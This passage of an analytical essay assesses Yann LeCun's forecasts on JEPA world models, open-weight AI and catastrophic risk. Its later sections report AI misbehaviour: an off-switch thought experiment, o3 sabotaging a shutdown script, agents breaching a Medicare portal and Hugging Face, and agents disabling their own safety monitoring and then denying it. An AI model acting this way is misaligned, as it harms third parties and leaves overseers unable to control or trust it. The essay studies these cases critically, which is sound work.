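Without those pictures it fails completely. To move a cup, the arm must first reach for it, which can make the scene look less like the goal. A planner that picks each move to reduce the distance to the goal will never make such a move.

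*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) solves the problem by adding a second predictor that looks further ahead. It finds a promising intermediate state, and the original predictor then works out the movements needed to get there. The paper compares this system with *vision-language-action models*, most of which start from a language model that can take in pictures and learn to output robot movements. Each system made 50 attempts per object:

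| System | How people specified the goal | Cup moved | Box moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2-AC | Picture | 0% | 0% |
| V-JEPA 2-AC with a second level | Picture | 70% | 60% |
| Octo | Picture | 0% | 0% |
| π₀-FAST-DROID | Words | 52% | 18% |
| π₀.₅-DROID | Words | 68% | 36% |

This is probably the strongest JEPA result of 2026, because the robot is real and the system learned from about 77 times less data than the systems it was compared with. The difference with the cup is one success in 50, which is too small to be meaningful. The difference with the box is more impressive, though the JEPA system also received the gripper's final position, which is more exact than an instruction in words.

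Assran and colleagues report that V-JEPA 2-AC's errors accumulate when it feeds its own predictions back into itself to predict further ahead, as LeCun said an LLM's errors do. Observing the scene again after each movement limits this problem. A reasoning model can recover in a similar way by checking its work, but it usually has only its own text to check.

### Plans whose levels are learned

In 2024 LeCun said there was "zero demonstration" of hierarchical planning in which a system had learned the levels itself (02:36:20). His example of hierarchical planning was a trip from New York to Paris. The traveller breaks the trip into successively smaller goals, such as getting to the airport, finding a taxi and standing up from the chair, but doesn't plan the whole journey as a series of muscle movements.

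H-JEPA is the closest thing to such a demonstration so far. It stacks several JEPAs, each looking further ahead than the one below and learning its own representation. In one simulation, a four-legged "ant" had to find its way through a maze. The higher levels learned to drop the positions of the legs and keep the ant's location, which is roughly the abstraction LeCun wanted. With three levels, the system reached the goal in 73% of attempts, compared with 18% with one level, and used less computation. When all the levels had to share one representation, it succeeded only about half as often, so the learned abstractions helped.

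The result is promising but narrow. The higher levels discarded very little in simulations of pushing a block or lifting a cube. Adding a third level made performance worse with the block, probably because there was too little training data. The researchers also chose the number of levels and how far ahead each one looked. With real robots, Zhang and colleagues only compared the planned paths with those of human operators and didn't let the system control an arm.

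### The bet against generative models

LeCun bet that the models which learn how the world works from video would be "JEPA-like" and not generative. The most direct evidence comes from V-JEPA 2. Assran and colleagues adapted Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generating model, to plan movements in the same way as V-JEPA 2-AC, on the same kind of graphics card. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement and never moved the cup or the box to its destination. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds, even though it evaluated ten times as many movements, and in that lab it moved the cup to its destination in 80% of attempts and the box in 50%.

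That is a large advantage, but the team that built V-JEPA 2 ran the comparison, and it believed nobody had previously reported using Cosmos to control a robot. A team that specialised in Cosmos might have got better results from it.

Generative world models have meanwhile become very good at their main purpose, generating scenes. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates scenes that users can move through in real time. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that produces up to a minute of high-resolution video, keeps the scene consistent in three dimensions, and can turn footage of real places into simulations for robotics.

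LeCun told Fridman that nobody knew how to represent a probability distribution over all possible video frames in a useful way (00:20:20). Models like Atlas largely avoid the problem by using *diffusion*. They learn to remove noise from an image step by step, so they can produce a plausible frame without calculating the probability of every possible one. A plausible video may still get the physics wrong. INSAIT's *New Benchmark “Physics-IQ” Challenges AI Video Models’ Understanding of the Physical World* describes a test with 396 real videos, from fluids to solid objects, on which generative models still showed a significant gap.

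JEPAs have trouble with uncertainty too. The usual kind makes a single prediction, which is a problem when the car ahead might turn left or right. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026), a review of the field, describes a version that predicts a range of outcomes, but researchers had studied it only in theory and toy experiments.

Researchers are also starting to combine the two approaches. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes systems that put JEPA representations inside vision-language-action models. LeCun called it "cheating" to use language to make up for poor vision (00:34:22), but he also accepted Fridman's suggestion that an LLM could make the high-level plans while a JEPA handled the movements (00:49:33). If such hybrids win, he will have been right about the representations but will have underestimated the language model's contribution.

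### Cars, kitchens and AMI Labs

LeCun's everyday tests were a car that learns to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can, and a robot that clears the dinner table and fills the dishwasher, as a 10-year-old can (00:08:55). Waymo's driverless taxis carry passengers within set areas of several American cities, but they fail the first test because they needed far more than 20 hours of driving data.

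The comparison is slightly unfair, because a 17-year-old has already spent 17 years learning how objects move. V-JEPA 2-AC offers a fairer one, since it was trained on a large amount of video and then on only 62 hours of robot data, though it learned only to move objects around on a table.

Robots have made more progress with housework, and without a JEPA. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot running the model π₀.₅ as it tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The robot made mistakes and was far from a general household helper, but LeCun had said that robotics would make no significant progress until systems could train themselves to understand how the world works (02:30:41). π₀.₅ outputs movements directly and doesn't search through predicted futures, so a robot can do a fair amount of housework without the kind of planning he thinks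 essential.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has so far shown little beyond research. It contributed to H-JEPA, whose code is public. Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president for world models, said in September that the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. AMI has explored uses in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors, but hasn't discussed product plans. This is normal for a company less than a year old, and it means outsiders can't yet judge whether the design works at scale.

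### Verdicts

LeCun's description of how poorly early-2024 LLMs understood the physical world has held up. Whether LLMs could learn to understand it through more training on pictures and video is still an open question, and his byte count doesn't settle it.

His bet on JEPA is also still open. JEPAs beat a generative model at controlling a robot arm, and they matched or beat models built on language models at moving a cup and a box. But all of these tests were small and came from groups working on JEPA.

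LeCun was partly right about robots. A machine that learns to drive or clear a table as quickly as a young person still seems some way off, but robots that don't plan with a world model have progressed more than he expected.

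## Open source and the risk of catastrophe

LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he sees the concentration of power through proprietary AI as "a much bigger danger than everything else" (02:26:29). He expects people to get almost all their information through AI assistants. If a handful of companies control the assistants, they will influence which political opinions, languages and values people encounter. He therefore thinks that restricting access to models so that terrorists can't use them would lead to a worse future.

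This argument holds only if open models are good enough to compete with closed ones. The risk of releasing them must also be small, because a company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

### Do most AI systems use open platforms?

LeCun used "open source" loosely, for models such as Llama 2, so open-weight models are a fair test of his claims about open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

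Many developers reach AI models through a gateway, a service that connects them to several companies' models and counts the tokens each model processes. On the gateway run by Vercel, a web-hosting company, open-weight models' share of tokens rose from about 11% in April 2026 to 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*, and was above 70% by October, according to heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026). At Databricks, a data company that serves large businesses, the open-weight share rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November, according to Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026). The lowest estimate, 19% of business use, comes from Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026). Menlo invests in Anthropic, which sells closed models, but it also found an increase, from 11% a year earlier.

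*Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that in August open-weight models processed 56% of Vercel's tokens but received 14% of the estimated spending. Tokens from closed models therefore cost nearly eight times as much on average, and customers still thought them worth buying for some work. In Menlo Ventures' data, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google receive 95% of what businesses spend on connecting their software to AI models. LeCun had warned about control by "three companies on the west coast of the US" (01:40:35).

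Token counts are also a poor guide to how many people use a model. Agents account for 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter, another gateway, so a few developers running agents on a cheap model can use more tokens than many people asking questions. The best-known chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, run on closed models. But open models are slightly ahead among developers. In Mozilla's survey, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones, and half used both.

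LeCun made a more definite forecast in July 2025, in a talk transcribed in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025). The journalist Nicholas Thompson asked how many foundation models the world would be using in three to five years. LeCun expected one or two dominant open platforms, as Linux is on servers, and two or three proprietary ones serving niche markets. Closed models are still used far beyond niche markets, but his forecast was for 2028 at the earliest.

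LeCun probably didn't expect the open platforms to be mostly Chinese. Eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in August were open-weight, and Chinese companies built seven of those. This fits awkwardly with the political diversity he wanted, since Chinese models often avoid subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. But because DeepSeek-R1's weights are open, the search company Perplexity was able to retrain it to answer questions about such subjects, and released that version in February 2025.

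### Did giving models away hurt Meta?

LeCun argued that Meta could give its models away without losing revenue because it earns its money from advertising and business customers (01:44:36). He said Meta already had the users, outside developers would improve the models, and the company could buy any application that proved useful.

At first Meta followed the open-source approach that LeCun advocated. It released Llama 3 in April 2024 and a version with 405 billion parameters in July, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published the essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Llama 4 followed in April 2025 and disappointed many developers. Meta never released Behemoth, the largest model announced in that series. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

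Meta's next series, Muse Spark, was closed at first. In September, Constantin reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) that the company would not say whether it would release the weights of version 1.3. Meta then released the weights of another version on 15 October, which it announced in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

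Under the licence, a company with revenue above $20 million a month needs a separate agreement to use the model in its products (Lambert 2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*). Meta announced its strongest models, Muse Wonder, a few days earlier and has kept them closed.

None of this proves that openness cost Meta money. Its revenue, nearly all from advertising, grew from about $165 billion in 2024 to about $201 billion in 2025. But Meta now also sells developers access to Muse models, and a free copy competes with that business. LeCun's reasoning therefore suits Meta less well than it did when the company sold advertising but not AI.

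### How quickly breakthroughs spread

LeCun predicted that any breakthrough would spread "really quickly" (02:18:35). Even if a company kept its method secret, he said, others would know the result was possible and worth trying to reproduce.

Reasoning models fit this well. DeepSeek released R1, with its weights and an account of its training, 130 days after OpenAI previewed o1. R1 scored 79.8% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 79.2% for the full version of o1.

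The gap between open and closed models has remained short. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap is longer for some skills, such as cybersecurity, where Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). These comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the full gap is probably longer.

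LeCun was right about how quickly AI abilities spread, but that speed complicates his case for openness. If a closed model acquires a dangerous ability, people may be able to download a model with the same ability within months.

### Gradual progress and the ten-year forecast

LeCun's case against an AI catastrophe starts from the idea that human-level AI will not arrive as a single event (02:04:35). He expected it to take at least a decade, which would give people time to make it safe. His timeline had barely changed by July 2025, when he said that just getting on a good path to human-level AI would take "no less than five years", and probably longer.

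Progress has indeed been gradual so far, in that no laboratory has switched on a machine that could suddenly do everything. But gradual progress can still be unsafe. *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes how people could gradually lose control by handing more and more decisions to systems pursuing measurable goals that don't quite match what people want.

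AI has also developed in a different order from the one LeCun expected. He thought engineers would first build systems about as intelligent as a cat or a parrot and learn to put guardrails on those (02:08:59). Instead, they built systems that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis but still lack much of a cat's physical common sense. Engineers are therefore learning to put guardrails on systems that can already break into computers.

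### Does an AI need a desire to dominate?

LeCun said that humans, baboons and wolves try to dominate others because evolution gave them that drive, while orangutans lack it despite being nearly as intelligent as people (02:10:48). He concluded that an AI wouldn't want to dominate unless someone built the desire into it.

The usual reply is that an AI could seek power as a means to another goal. Money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal, so a capable system might try to get them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made this argument to LeCun in a public exchange on Facebook in 2019, using the example of a robot meant to fetch coffee.

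Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee, and there is a probability p that someone will switch it off first. It can disable the switch at a cost of c. Its expected rewards are:

- Leave the switch alone: 1 − p
- Disable the switch: 1 − c

A robot that maximises its expected reward will disable its off switch whenever c, the reward it gives up by doing so, is less than p, the probability of being switched off. If p is 1% and c is 0.001, it will disable the switch even though nobody gave it a desire to survive or to rule.

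LeCun replied that nobody sensible would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. For example, a penalty larger than p for touching the switch would solve the problem. This is a good answer for the switch, but the robot might also lock the door or mislead its owner, and the designers would need a penalty for each of those. The disagreement is about whether people can specify thoroughly enough what they don't want, and an AI's lack of an instinct to dominate doesn't settle that.

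Experiments provide some evidence of the behaviour Russell described. In May 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported tests in which OpenAI's o3 received a warning that the computer would shut down while it was working through a series of mathematics problems. The model sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Training that rewards finishing tasks could explain this even if the model has no wish to survive. The setting was artificial and the model followed the instructions in most runs, so the tests are only weak evidence of what a deployed system would do.

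### Jet engines and AI police

LeCun accepted that guardrails would sometimes fail and expected engineers to correct them one by one (02:13:09). He compared this to jet engines, which became extremely reliable over decades without anyone finding a general principle of engine safety.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that trial and error fails when the first serious error is fatal. LeCun calls that idea ridiculous. Much depends on whether weak systems fail in similar ways to strong ones, so that engineers can learn from the weak systems in time. One reason for doubt is that an AI may behave differently in tests than in use, whereas an engine behaves the same way on a test stand as on an aeroplane. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests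 that it suspected it was being tested.

Thompson's simpler objection to the comparison in the 2025 talk was that aviation is one of the most heavily regulated industries. LeCun answered that medical and driving systems also need approval, and that chatbots don't because their risk of causing major harm is small. He also conceded that choosing the right objectives and guardrails is "not a solved problem".

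LeCun expected good AIs to stop any AI that went rogue: "my smart AI police against your rogue AI" (02:10:03). Companies already use AI to watch other AI, and defenders can use the same models as attackers to find weaknesses in software. But an attacker may need only one weakness that the defender has missed. AI police trained the same way as the rogue system could share its faults.

LeCun added that bad people won't have "superior technology to the good people" (02:28:00). Defenders now have an advantage over people who rely on downloaded models, partly because closed models are ahead of open ones. If open models caught up completely, as LeCun would like, defenders would lose that part of their advantage.

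### The agent incidents of 2026

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In June one agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the government learned of the breach only in September, and that the prime minister called its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". In July OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models.

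LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about these incidents, which he called "totally preventable". In his view, the agents had only done what they were asked to do, in sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed".

He is probably right about the sandboxes. Better security would have prevented at least some of the harm, and nothing OpenAI has published shows that an agent wanted power. But his explanation is less reassuring than he suggests. If the agents broke into other organisations' computers while doing an assigned task, they took a harmful step towards an ordinary goal, which is what Russell warned about.

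Two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October are harder to attribute to a sandbox. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports that agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and that one then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI suggested that this might be harmless over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. The cases show that an agent can interfere with the systems meant to control it, which is a problem for the idea of AI police. They don't establish a desire to dominate, since a clumsy attempt to finish a task could look the same.

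The 19 incidents are poor evidence for or against a risk of extinction. People discovered them and the known damage was limited, but a more capable agent might be harder to detect and stop.

LeCun had in fact anticipated the loss of control. When he described the objection that "LLMs are not controllable", he said that the people who raise it are right (02:12:27). He promised safety only for objective-driven AI, his own proposed design, which would choose actions by minimising a cost:

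total cost = cost of failing at the task + cost of breaking a guardrail

The system would pick the action with the lowest predicted total cost. In principle, it could not ignore its guardrails the way an LLM can ignore an instruction. It could still break one by accident if its world model predicted wrongly or the engineers wrote the guardrail badly.

Companies have deployed agents built on LLMs instead of this design, so LeCun's main argument for safety doesn't apply to the systems that caused the incidents. To be unconcerned about those systems, he has to believe that LLMs are too limited to do serious harm, but they have proved considerably more capable than he expected.

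### Biological weapons

LeCun said studies increasingly suggested that an LLM "doesn't help you design or build a bioweapon" if you already have a search engine and a library (01:55:39). He added that laboratory work takes practical skill an LLM can't supply. He also claimed, falsely, that no country had ever used biological weapons. Japan used them in China during the Second World War.

Two studies from January 2024 were probably among those he had in mind. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of the research institute RAND had small teams spend seven weeks planning a hypothetical attack. Some teams had an LLM and the internet, and others had only the internet. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were.

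OpenAI's *Building an Early Warning System for LLM-Aided Biological Threat Creation* describes a trial with 50 biology experts and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with about 25 people in each condition, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. LeCun's summary was fair but a little too confident.

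Later models help more with planning. In a trial Anthropic described when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The groups were small, and Anthropic ran the trial on its own model. But *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also reports a large effect, with novices who had LLMs about four times as accurate on security-relevant biology questions as those with only the internet.

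*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of tasks in a real laboratory. Four of the 77 people with LLMs completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The LLM group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Success on a typical task was estimated to be 1.4 times as likely with LLMs, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are consistent with LeCun's point about the difficulty of laboratory work, at least for models from mid-2025.

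The companies no longer treat the risk as negligible. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, including programs that detect and block dangerous requests about biology, because it could not rule out that the model would give substantial help. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent that July. In November 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, one for general use with strong biology safeguards and one that biomedical and cybersecurity organisations must apply to use.

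These safeguards work less well for open-weight models. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training, but anyone who downloads a model can retrain it, and its developer can't see what people ask it. Keeping models closed can therefore delay misuse by roughly the time open models take to catch up.

### Verdicts

LeCun's forecast that most AI systems will use open platforms is unresolved. He gave no date, but usage is trending in that direction. It is also unclear whether openness hurt Meta, since nobody knows what the company would have earned by keeping Llama closed. His forecast that breakthroughs would spread quickly has held up.

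Progress towards human-level AI has been gradual, as LeCun said it would be, but his forecast that reaching it would take at least a decade can't be confirmed before 2034. No incident has refuted his claim that AI will have no desire to dominate, but it remains unsettled, and AI could be dangerous even if he is right. It is also unknown whether his guardrails and AI police would work, because nobody has yet tested his design on a powerful system.

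LeCun was right that LLMs are not controllable, as the incidents of 2026 show. He was partly right about biological weapons. His claim fitted the evidence of early 2024 and still largely fits the laboratory evidence, but it no longer holds for planning.
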